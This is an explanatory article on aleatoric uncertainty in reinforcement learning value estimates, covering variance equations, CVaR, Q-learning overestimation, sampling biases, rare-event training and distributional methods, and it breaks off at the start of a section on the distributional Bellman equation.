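# Aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning value estimates

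## How random failures enter a value estimate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many methods depend on value estimates, which are running guesses at how much reward will follow an action. Chance makes these estimates harder to learn. A robot arm may drop the same cup once in every ten attempts, however long it has practised, so the reward for reaching towards the cup is sometimes high and sometimes low, and the agent has to estimate an average of widely different outcomes. Chance also makes the estimates harder to interpret, because two actions with the same average reward can carry very different risks.

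Aleatoric uncertainty, named after *alea*, Latin for dice, is the spread in outcomes that chance causes. More data does not remove it, but does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is the agent's doubt from having seen too little. In *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lockwood and Si (2022) give chess as a game with no aleatoric uncertainty and poker as one where it matters a great deal.

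### States, actions and values

Most reinforcement learning research models problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent chooses an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and makes a transition to another state. The transition is random when the same action in the same state can lead to different states. Its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

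The return is the total reward that the agent collects from some moment on. Later rewards usually count for less: each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the successive rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after a two-step delay adds 8.1 to the return. Short tasks that always end don't need discounting and can use γ = 1.

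When transitions or rewards are random, the return G is random too. The value of a state is the average of G from that state under a given policy, and the value of an action is the average after taking that action and then following the policy. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues describe the standard aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return. An agent that chooses by this average alone is risk-neutral.

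If the environment is known, each state has an exact value, however widely the returns scatter, because the value is the average return. Similarly, the average throw of a fair die is exactly 3.5, although nobody can predict the next throw and no throw shows 3.5.

Values at neighbouring states fit together. The return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent lands, and taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

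v(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) [ r(s, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability that state s′ follows state s under the policy, r(s, s′) is the reward for that transition, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that does not know the probabilities can still use the relation. After each step, it shifts its estimate of v(s) a little towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times its current estimate of v(s′). Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping, and the difference between the target and the old estimate of v(s) is the temporal-difference error.

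### A safe action and a risky one

One small example will serve throughout. An agent makes a single choice between two actions. The safe action always pays 4. The risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 and pays 6, and fails with probability 0.1 and pays −c, where c is the failure penalty. The value of the risky action is

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × c = 5.4 − 0.1c

and the standard deviation of its return, the usual measure of spread, is the distance between the two outcomes times √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3(6 + c).

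| Penalty c | Mean of risky action | Standard deviation | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 1.8 | Risky |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | Risky |
| 14 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Indifferent |
| 20 | 3.4 | 7.8 | Safe |

Raising the penalty for failure, c, lowers the risky action's mean and widens its spread, but only the lower mean affects a risk-neutral agent's choice. At c = 13, the risky action averages 4.1 with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the agent takes it because its mean is 0.1 higher than the alternative's. At c = 20, the agent gives up the risky action because the larger penalty has lowered that mean. The agent is still risk-neutral, although an observer might describe it as cautious.

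The recycling robot task in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has the same structure. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Searching earns the highest reward but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot needs rescuing. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* lets users vary the rewards and probabilities. With the basic settings, recharging is the best action when the battery is low. Setting the rescue penalty to zero makes searching equally good, and changing a transition probability to 0.9 makes searching best at either battery level.

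### Spread, sampling error and doubt

The uncertainty of a value can mean several different quantities. One is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of individual returns. In the running example with c = 0, a single return from the risky action has a standard deviation of 1.8, and trying the action more times does not reduce it.

An agent can estimate an unknown value by averaging the returns it has seen. The standard deviation of that average, called the sampling error, is the spread of one return divided by √n, where n is the number of independent tries. After 100 tries, the sampling error is 0.18 with no penalty and 0.6 with c = 14. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 324 tries with no penalty and 3,600 with c = 14. At c = 13, the two actions differ in value by only 0.1, and the agent needs about 3,250 tries to bring the sampling error down to that difference. A rare, heavy penalty therefore slows learning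 even for an agent that ignores spread when choosing actions.

Doubt about the transition probabilities is a property of what the agent knows. A Bayesian agent holds a probability distribution over the possible failure rates and updates it with each try. The usual choice for discrete outcomes is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally: the agent begins as if it had already seen a few outcomes of each kind and adds the real counts. Suppose it begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and that failures then turn up in exactly a tenth of its tries. Each possible failure rate implies a value for the risky action, so the doubt carries over to the value:

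| Tries | Failure rate (mean ± standard deviation) | Value at c = 0 (mean ± standard deviation) | Spread of a single return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 ± 0.103 | 5.00 ± 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.108 ± 0.031 | 5.35 ± 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 ± 0.010 | 5.40 ± 0.06 | 1.8 |

*EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian exploration, proves that with this kind of prior, the variance of the agent's belief about transitions shrinks no faster than 1/n² and no slower than 1/n. In the example, the variance shrinks at the 1/n rate because failures keep occurring. If the action led to the same state every time, the variance would shrink at the 1/n² rate.

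After 100 tries the sampling error and the Bayesian doubt are both about 0.18, which makes it tempting to treat them as one thing. A lucky start separates them. The risky action succeeds ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. With c = 14, an agent on such a run sees an average of 6 and no spread at all, so its estimated sampling error is zero. The Bayesian agent with the same data puts the failure rate at one in twelve and the value at 4.3, give or take 1.5. (The next section deals with the way luck of this kind biases learned averages.)

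Any value therefore has two distributions associated with it. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return, which here means a spike at 6 and a smaller one at −c. The posterior over values is the agent's belief about the average return. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sample from this posterior by drawing one set of transition probabilities from the agent's beliefs and averaging over the randomness that remains under it. As data accumulates, the posterior narrows to a single point, while the return distribution keeps its two spikes. Luis and colleagues link the return distribution to risk-averse decisions, such as those in medical treatment, and the posterior to exploration, since an agent gains by trying actions whose values it does not know but not by repeating actions whose results are merely random.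 *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also addresses exploration, using neural networks that estimate both a value and the uncertainty about it. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, handle both kinds of uncertainty at once by treating the transition probabilities as random variables and applying a risk measure to the resulting return.

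In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) call the spread of returns internal variance and the error from an estimated model parametric variance. Which one matters depends on who is using the estimate. They studied a mail-order firm deciding which of its 1.72 million customers should get the next catalogue. With so many customers, the luck of individual sales averages out, so the firm had reason to care only about errors in its model. Mannor and colleagues divided the firm's records into segments, estimated the expected profit per customer from each segment (about $5.88 on the full data), and measured how much the estimates varied. The standard deviation was $0.35 with 0.66 million transitions per segment and $0.16 with 16.26 million. Twenty-five times the data therefore reduced the error by a little more than half. The square-root rule for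 independent samples predicts a reduction to one fifth, so it can underestimate the error on real records.

Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose that a warning light comes on in a random tenth of attempts, and that the risky action fails exactly when the light is on. An agent that cannot see the light faces a 10% risk of failure that more attempts will not reduce. An agent with a sensor can take the 6 when the light is off and the safe 4 when it is on, for an average of 5.8 whatever the penalty for failure. Its return still has a standard deviation of 0.6 because the light is unpredictable. Lockwood and Si similarly point out that adding a feature to a dataset can separate cases that used to look like noise, and they regard the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a heuristic that depends on context. They still class the fog of war in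 the strategy game StarCraft II, which hides parts of the map, as aleatoric, because no amount of training lets an agent see through it.

### The variance of a return over several steps

Most tasks take more than one step, and a failure can happen at any of them. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, found a counterpart of the Bellman equation for the variance of the return. His own proof works through distribution functions, but he credits Daniel Heyman with noticing a shorter route, by way of the law of total variance. For any random quantities X and Y,

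Var(X) = Var( E[X | Y] ) + E[ Var(X | Y) ]

If X is height and Y is country, the variance of height across the world is the variance between national averages plus the average variance within a country.

Let X be the return from state s and Y the next state. Once the agent has landed in s′, the return is r(s, s′) plus γ times the return from s′. Its average is then r(s, s′) + γv(s′). Its variance is γ²V(s′), where V is the variance of the return from a state: the reward is now a constant and adds nothing, and multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Putting both into the law gives Sobel's equation:

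V(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) [ r(s, s′) + γ v(s′) ]² − v(s)² + γ² Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′)

The part before the last sum is the variance due to the next transition, and the last sum is the variance due to everything after it. The derivation assumes that the two states determine the reward. When the reward is random even given both states, *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (Ma, Yu and Satir, 2019) makes the assumption hold by including the reward in the state.

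The agent now passes through three states in a row, A, B and C. In each it advances with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. Failure ends the task with no reward, success at C gives a reward of 6, and there is no discounting. The calculation works backwards from C, which is the risky action from before, with value 5.4 and variance 1.8² = 3.24. From B the agent reaches C with probability 0.9, so the value of B is 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86. The next transition contributes 0.9 × 5.4² − 4.86² = 2.624 to the variance at B, and the later one contributes 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.916.

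| State | Value | Variance from coming transition | Variance from later transitions | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.400 | 3.240 | 0 | 3.240 | 1.80 |
| B | 4.860 | 2.624 | 2.916 | 5.540 | 2.35 |
| A | 4.374 | 2.126 | 4.986 | 7.112 | 2.67 |

A direct calculation confirms the bottom row. From A, the agent earns 6 with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 36 × 0.729 × 0.271 = 7.112.

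*From Dirichlet to Rubin* (2022) states an equivalent result for tasks of fixed length, that the variance of the return equals the average sum of the one-step variances. In the chain, A, B and C contribute 2.126, 2.362 and 2.624. C contributes the most, even though the agent reaches it only 81% of the time, because the agent loses more expected return by failing there. If every failure also carries a penalty of 14, the value at A drops to 0.58 and the standard deviation rises to 8.89. The agent now strongly prefers a safe 4 to the chain, although the same penalty left it indifferent when the task had a single step. Later sections discuss how such thresholds change with task length.

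Discounting is often interpreted as a chance that the process will stop. In the chain, that chance gives a value of 4.374 and a variance of 7.112. A reward of 6 that is certain to arrive, but loses a tenth of its worth at each of three steps, has the same value but zero variance. *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves the general result that a random stopping time gives the same mean as discounting but a larger variance. Replacing a chance of failure with a discount factor therefore keeps the values correct but understates the risk.

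Agents can learn the variance from experience much as they learn the value. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the average return and the average squared return, which both obey linear equations, and subtract the square of the first from the second. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) estimates the variance more directly by treating the squared temporal-difference error as a reward and squaring the usual discount. At state C the error is +0.6 after a success and −5.4 after a failure, so the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 29.16 = 3.24, the correct variance. Failures contribute nine tenths of that figure, and an agent that has not yet failed observes no variance.

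### Scores that take account of risk

A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average return to reduce the spread of returns or make bad outcomes less severe. It needs a score other than the mean. The two common choices in this field are conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that a policy with a good mean can still have a small probability of large losses. (Authors who count losses instead of rewards average over the upper tail, which is equivalent.) With c = 0, the worst tenth of the risky action's outcomes are all failures, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0. The worst fifth is half failures and half successes, so its average is 3. For any α from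 0.1 upwards, the risky action's CVaR is 6 − 0.6/α, which reaches 4 at α = 0.3 and the ordinary mean of 5.4 at α = 1. The safe action's CVaR is 4 at every α. An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore picks the safe action, even though failure carries no penalty and the risky action has a much higher average return.

Outcomes that come in lumps, as these do, call for care with the definition. A common version takes the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, the point that cuts off the worst fraction α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives this reading for continuous distributions, where it is exact. In the example the quantile at α = 0.2 is 6, every return is at or below 6, and the "worst fifth" would average 5.4 instead of 3. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several definitions of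 the measure under another of its names and found that they can disagree whenever the distribution has jumps. A formula that handles both cases appears in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026):

CVaR(X) = the largest value, over all η, of η − E[(η − X)₊] / α

The subscript plus means that negative amounts count as zero, so the formula starts with a target η and subtracts a penalty for falling short of it. At α = 0.2, the best target is 6. The average shortfall is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the formula gives 6 − 0.6/0.2 = 3.

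The quantile alone, known as value at risk, is a poor substitute for CVaR. At α = 0.2, the quantile is 6 whether the penalty for a failure is 0 or 14, while CVaR falls from 3 to −4. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, list as one advantage of CVaR that it reflects dangers beyond the quantile.

The mean-minus-spread score is E(G) − kσ(G), where σ is the standard deviation and k sets how cautious the agent is. Ma and colleagues trace its use to inventory management. For the risky action with c = 0, the score is 5.4 − 1.8k, which falls below the safe action's score of 4 once k exceeds about 0.78. The agent therefore chooses the risky action at k = 0.5 but the safe one at k = 1.

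The score is easy to compute, but it penalizes returns above the mean as much as returns below it. For example, an action that yields a reward of 4 with probability 0.9 and 24 with probability 0.1 can never do worse than the safe action. Yet its mean and standard deviation are both 6, so at k = 1 it scores 0 and the agent rejects it. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4, the same as the safe action's.

Both scores are harder than the mean to plan with over several steps. A risk-neutral agent can plan one step at a time, because a continuation with a higher value stays better whatever comes before it. Sobel showed with a small example that the variance lacks this property. Two continuations, with γ = 0.5, both have zero variance from every state. State 1 is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and state 2 is worth 2 under both. If a coin toss first sends the agent to state 1 or state 2, the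 variance becomes 0.0625 with the first continuation and 0.25 with the second. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) identifies this lack of a principle of optimality as one obstacle to simple recursive algorithms. It also proves some versions of the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs* notes a related complication for CVaR, which is that the best policy generally depends on the history of the task as well as the current state. An agent that has already collected a large reward may stay out of the worst tenth of outcomes after a failure that would put an agent with less reward, in the same state, among them.

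## How luck biases a learned average in roulette and rare accidents

The values in the running example came from known probabilities. An agent usually has to learn values from its own tries, and luck can push its estimates consistently too high or too low. The direction of the error depends on how the agent uses its estimates and which actions it keeps trying.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is one of the best-known ways to learn values. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After taking the action, receiving a reward r and landing in state s′, it updates the entry:

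Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, so the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), assumes that the agent will next take the action that currently looks best. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target. (The previous section used the same letter for the CVaR fraction.)

The target is noisy because r and s′ are single draws. The running example ends after one choice, so the target for the risky action is the reward, 6 or −c, and never the action's value. Suppose c = 14, the learning rate is 0.1, and the estimate is already correct at 4. From there, a success raises the estimate by 0.2 and a failure lowers it by 1.8. After one failure, the agent needs seven successes in a row to get the estimate back above 4.

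With a constant learning rate α, the estimate never stops moving. Its standard deviation settles at √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single return. With a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates to that entry, the estimate is a plain average of all targets so far, and the noise fades as n grows.

| Learning rate | Remaining noise at c = 0 | Remaining noise at c = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.38 |
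| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 1/n, after 1,000 tries | 0.06 | 0.19 |

A learning rate of 1/n gives old targets as much weight as new ones. This does no harm in a one-step task, where every target comes from the same distribution. In longer tasks, though, the early targets include early estimates of the next state's value, which may be badly wrong. A rate such as 1/n^0.8 is a compromise that still shrinks the noise but gives old targets less weight.

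### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten is about 1.54 on average, because taking the maximum selects the action with the luckiest error. This average is about 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

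Economists call a related effect the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that it also inflates the benefits researchers predict for a decision policy when they evaluate it with a model fitted to data.

Q-learning takes such a maximum at every update, and bootstrapping passes the error to other states and actions. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning and explains that it can persist throughout training when agents update their estimates from other imperfect estimates.

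Roulette shows how large the error can become. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) gave the agent 170 different $1 bets and one action that stops play and pays nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After each bet, the agent faces the same choices again, regardless of how much money it has left. The best policy is to stop immediately, so nearly every bet has a true value of −$0.053. The discount factor was 0.95, all estimates started at $0, and each trial updated all 171 actions.

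After 100,000 trials, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67, averaged over ten runs. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, the estimates were $9.58 to $9.64.

The bets' estimates are almost identical, so the luck of individual bets has nearly averaged out, but all the bets still share an error. Early in learning, a few wins lifted the highest estimate (the return on a single-number bet has a standard deviation of $5.76), and every bet's target includes 0.95 times that estimate. A shared error of E dollars adds 0.95E to every target, so an update with learning rate α removes only a fraction 0.05α of the error. After 100,000 updates, a little over half of an initial error remains if the learning rate is 1/n, and about a tenth remains if it is 1/n^0.8.

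### Two estimators

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and picks one at random to update after each step. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but uses that action's value from B. The agent updates the two tables from separate samples, so the luck that made an action look best in A does not affect its value in B. The agent can choose its actions using the average of the two tables. In roulette, double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning.

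The correction can make the estimate too low. In the running example with c = 0, the risky action is worth 5.4 on average. Suppose an agent knows the safe action is worth 4 and has tried the risky one twice. If it averages the two tries and takes the larger of that average and 4, its estimate of the best value averages 5.62. If it uses one try to pick the action and the other to value it, its estimate averages 5.26, because a failure on the first try (a 10% chance) makes it pick the safe action. Van Hasselt proves that this double estimator never overestimates on average and is unbiased when all the actions have the same value. That fits the roulette result, where the bets are almost equally bad and van Hasselt saw no significant underestimation.

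An agent can choose well with inaccurate value estimates, because it needs only the ranking of the actions. Van Hasselt also tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on a small grid, where each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability and the goal gave 5. The true value of the starting state is about 0.36. After 10,000 steps, double Q-learning was receiving much more reward per step than Q-learning, although its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to 0.36. An error that shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount does not change their ranking.

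### Giving up too early

If an agent overrates an action, it will keep choosing that action and the new results will tend to correct the estimate, but it may never retry an action it underrates.

An agent with c = 0 knows the safe action pays 4 and tries the risky one first. From then on, it always picks the action with the higher average, staying with the risky one in a tie. If the first try fails, the average is 0. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the average is 3. In both cases the agent switches to the safe action for good, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Later runs of failures raise the total chance of switching to 22%. Agents that switch earn an average of 1.4 less per choice from then on than they would from the risky action. Across all agents, the long-run estimate for the risky action averages about 4.6, below its true mean of 5.4.

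Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating whatever has worked produces a bias against risky and unfamiliar options. People and organizations can therefore look risk-averse without disliking risk, and so can the agents above, which compare only averages.

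The bias also arises when learners keep sampling after bad luck but sample less. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. Ten further draws bring an initial average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, whereas one further draw brings an initial average of −1 up only to an expected −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the aleatoric uncertainty, so when the standard deviation of the payoffs is 5, the bias is five times as large, at −0.705.

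Bayesian learners, who take their sample size into account, avoid only part of this bias. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average across learners. But with normal payoffs and a normal prior, most learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean if they sample more after a good start.

Slower learning helps at first. Denrell and March found that slow or imprecise adaptation weakens the bias but also makes learners persist with poor options. In the running example, if an agent starts from an estimate of 5.4 and uses a constant learning rate of 0.1, one failure lowers the estimate only to 4.86, and it takes three in a row to push it below 4. But with a constant rate, the estimate never settles. Four failures in a row take any estimate of up to 6 below 4, and such a run occurs after about 11,000 tries on average, so an agent that never explores eventually gives up the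 better action.

The usual safeguard is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random a small fraction ε of the time. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an agent that has switched to the safe action still tries the risky one about once in twenty choices. If its only earlier try failed, three successes raise the risky action's average to 4.5, and the agent returns to it after about 60 choices. Exploration helps the agent recover but leaves some bias in the average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that the average for each action is too low under common sampling rules, and its simulations include ε-greedy agents.

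*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) connects this downward bias with the upward one in roulette. Sampling promising actions more often biases their averages downwards, and picking the action that looks best biases its average upwards, so the net error can have either sign. The roulette experiment updated all actions equally often, which removed the downward bias. On the grid, the agent chose its own actions, and van Hasselt notes that this can reduce overestimation because an agent more often tries the actions it overrates.

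### Failures too rare to sample

An agent that tries the risky action from the previous section ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no failure, and rarer failures are even easier to miss. Suppose the action fails once in a thousand tries, with a penalty of 1,400. Its value is 0.999 × 6 − 0.001 × 1,400, or about 4.6. After 100 tries, no agent has an estimate near this value. Nine in ten have seen no failure and estimate it at 6, while the others have seen at least one and estimate it at −8 or lower.

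*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) proposes training in a simulator that produces failures more often than they really occur. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by multiplying each target by the true probability of what happened divided by its probability in the simulator. The average stays correct, and the agent sees enough failures to learn from them.

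The best simulated failure rate depends on how much failures contribute to the value. Here the contributions are 1.4 in size from failures and 5.994 from successes, so Frank and colleagues' method sets the failure rate to 1.4/(1.4 + 5.994), or about 19%. Each simulated failure then counts as −1,400 × 0.001/0.19, or about −7.4, and each success counts as about +7.4. A single weighted result has a standard deviation of 5.8, compared with 44.4 at the natural failure rate, so the agent needs about 59 times fewer tries for the same accuracy. The two contributions are not known in advance, so the method estimates them during learning.

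Frank and colleagues first tested their method on randomly generated tasks in which a large reward occurred with probability 0.001. They compared it with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which received 2,300 real steps for each step of their method, enough for about a 90% chance that the reward would occur at least once. Their method still had the lower error.

They also evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and undelivered traffic cost $200,000 per unit per mile per hour. The method raised the simulated failure rate until each link broke about every 54 days, and its estimate converged quickly. Ordinary learning needed much longer runs to reach the same value, which matters when each episode simulates ten years of traffic.

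The method needs the true failure probability as an input. If the action above really fails twice in a thousand tries but the weights are calculated for one failure in a thousand, the estimate still converges to 4.6 instead of the true value of 3.2. Extra simulated failures show how much a failure lowers the return, but not how often failures happen. Frank and colleagues also assume that the agent's current action doesn't affect whether a failure happens, and they only evaluate a fixed policy. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the idea to improving a policy by learning which simulated conditions give the least noisy estimate of how to change it.

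### Mistaking luck for control

Some agents learn without value estimates, by imitating episodes that went well. A model learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the return the episode achieved. The designer then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example.

Suppose the records in the running example contain both actions equally often. Every episode with a return of 6 used the risky action, so an agent asked for a return of 6 always chooses it, whatever the penalty c. The risky action is worth less than the safe one at c = 20, and it is worth −94.6 at c = 1,000, but the agent imitates only episodes that returned 6, and none of those are failures. More data from the same source would not help.

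*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a choice of three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain all three actions equally often, this gamble accounts for a third of the episodes with a reward of 1. A policy that imitates those episodes therefore averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, although the first action guarantees 1.

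They also prove more generally that, with unlimited data, such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In the running example, selecting episodes with a return of 6 changes the failure rate from 10% to zero, which violates this condition.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's own return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts episodes into groups, and training penalizes that network if its group labels help a second network predict how chance events turned out. The labels therefore come to describe what the agent did but not its luck. In the running example, all risky episodes would form one group. At c = 20 the group's average return is 3.4, so an agent asked for a return of 4 chooses the safe action.

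Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which the agent wins by making a 128 tile. ESPER won 81% of games at its best setting, compared with 70% for Conservative Q-learning, a method based on value estimates, and 57% for the return-conditioned agent. Training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its performance. ESPER depends on an adequate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

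*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the underlying mistake as a change of objective, because asking for a high return favours actions with a good upper tail over those with a good average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) similarly defends imitating successes as a cautious improvement that goes wrong only when the definition of success differs from the real objective. For example, suppose success is all that matters, and two equally common actions succeed 90% and 60% of the time. Imitating the successes means choosing the better action with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, which raises the success rate from 75% to 78%.

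A similar error affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for it with a small task called RiskyPath. The agent can take a two-step path that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal.

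An older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a demonstrator produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In effect, it assumes that the demonstrator can choose whether a shortcut succeeds. A lucky shortcut earns one point more than the safe path, so under the true rewards the model makes it e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The model gives the disastrous trajectory a probability near zero, although half of all attempted shortcuts end in disaster.

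Freire and colleagues gave the algorithms demonstrations from an optimal expert. The maximum entropy method performed poorly, as they had predicted. A later version, based on maximum causal entropy, performed well. It models the demonstrator as choosing each action before knowing its random outcome.

### Lowering the target by its spread

If luck inflates the highest estimates, an agent could subtract more from estimates with a wider spread. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) uses this idea in a method called STAC. Actor-critic methods train a critic network to estimate values and an actor network to choose actions the critic rates highly. This training favors actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as taking the maximum does in Q-learning.

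In STAC, the critic outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action, and its target is

r + γ [ μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′) ]

plus a term that encourages varied actions. The setting β controls the pessimism, and the actor also maximizes μ − βσ. This resembles the mean-minus-spread score from the previous section, except that σ covers the spread of the one-step target instead of the whole return.

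The deductions accumulate because each target already contains the deduction from the next step. In the three-state chain from the previous section, with β = 0.5 and no discounting, each step multiplies the score by 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, so state A scores 6 × 0.75³ = 2.53. Subtracting half the standard deviation of the whole return just once from the true mean of 4.37 gives 3.04.

Many earlier methods train two critics and use the lower estimate, which penalizes disagreement between critics, a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Özalp argues that this discourages the agent from exploring unfamiliar actions, and that a single critic that predicts a spread needs less computation. On nine simulated control tasks, with five runs each, STAC had the highest final score on four, a distributional method with two critics on four, and the widely used Soft Actor-Critic on one. Özalp chose β and the amount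 of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) separately for each task by final score, which favours STAC in the comparison.

The best β varied widely. These are final scores with the same dropout throughout:

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,278 | 6,931 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 157 | −78 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 70 | 46 |

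STAC's best setting was β = 0 in three of the nine tasks, including Swimmer, where it came first. The deduction for spread therefore did not contribute to its scores in those three tasks.

Özalp also trained STAC to steer a point past a circular danger zone towards a target. Each step inside the zone risked a penalty of 10, with a probability of 10% at the centre and about 0.2% at the edge. The straight route through the zone had the best average return. Agents with a higher β tended to go around the zone, as risk-averse agents should, although Özalp did only one training run for each setting.

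The main objection concerns what σ measures. Özalp calls it aleatoric but includes variation that arises because the actor keeps changing during training, and says that this occurs even in deterministic environments. That variation is not chance in the environment, and it would fade if the policy stopped changing. The results suggest that it matters. The deduction helped greatly in Hopper and Humanoid, which have deterministic dynamics, and did harm in LunarLander, which has random wind. (BipedalWalker, with random terrain, is an exception, since it did best at β = 0.375.)

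The mixture of sources in σ may help reduce overestimation, because the actor can exploit errors from any source. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to read σ as the risk of an action. Freezing the actor while the critic keeps learning would help separate the sources, because the part of σ due to policy changes would shrink and the part due to the environment would remain.

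## Learning the whole distribution of returns in Atari games

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, not just its mean and standard deviation. In the running example with c = 5, the risky action returns 6 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise. Its value is 4.9, a return that never occurs, and an agent that stores only this number cannot distinguish the risky action from one that always returns 4.9. The full distribution has two separate peaks, at 6 and −5.

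Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same kind of split in Space Invaders, a video game about shooting descending aliens. At one point, firing the laser too early would eventually lose the game. Their agent predicted a significant probability of a return of 0 for the actions that fired the laser. An average would have combined the returns from losing and surviving into a single value that matched neither outcome.

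### The distributional Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation relates average returns. The distributional version relates the random returns themselves:

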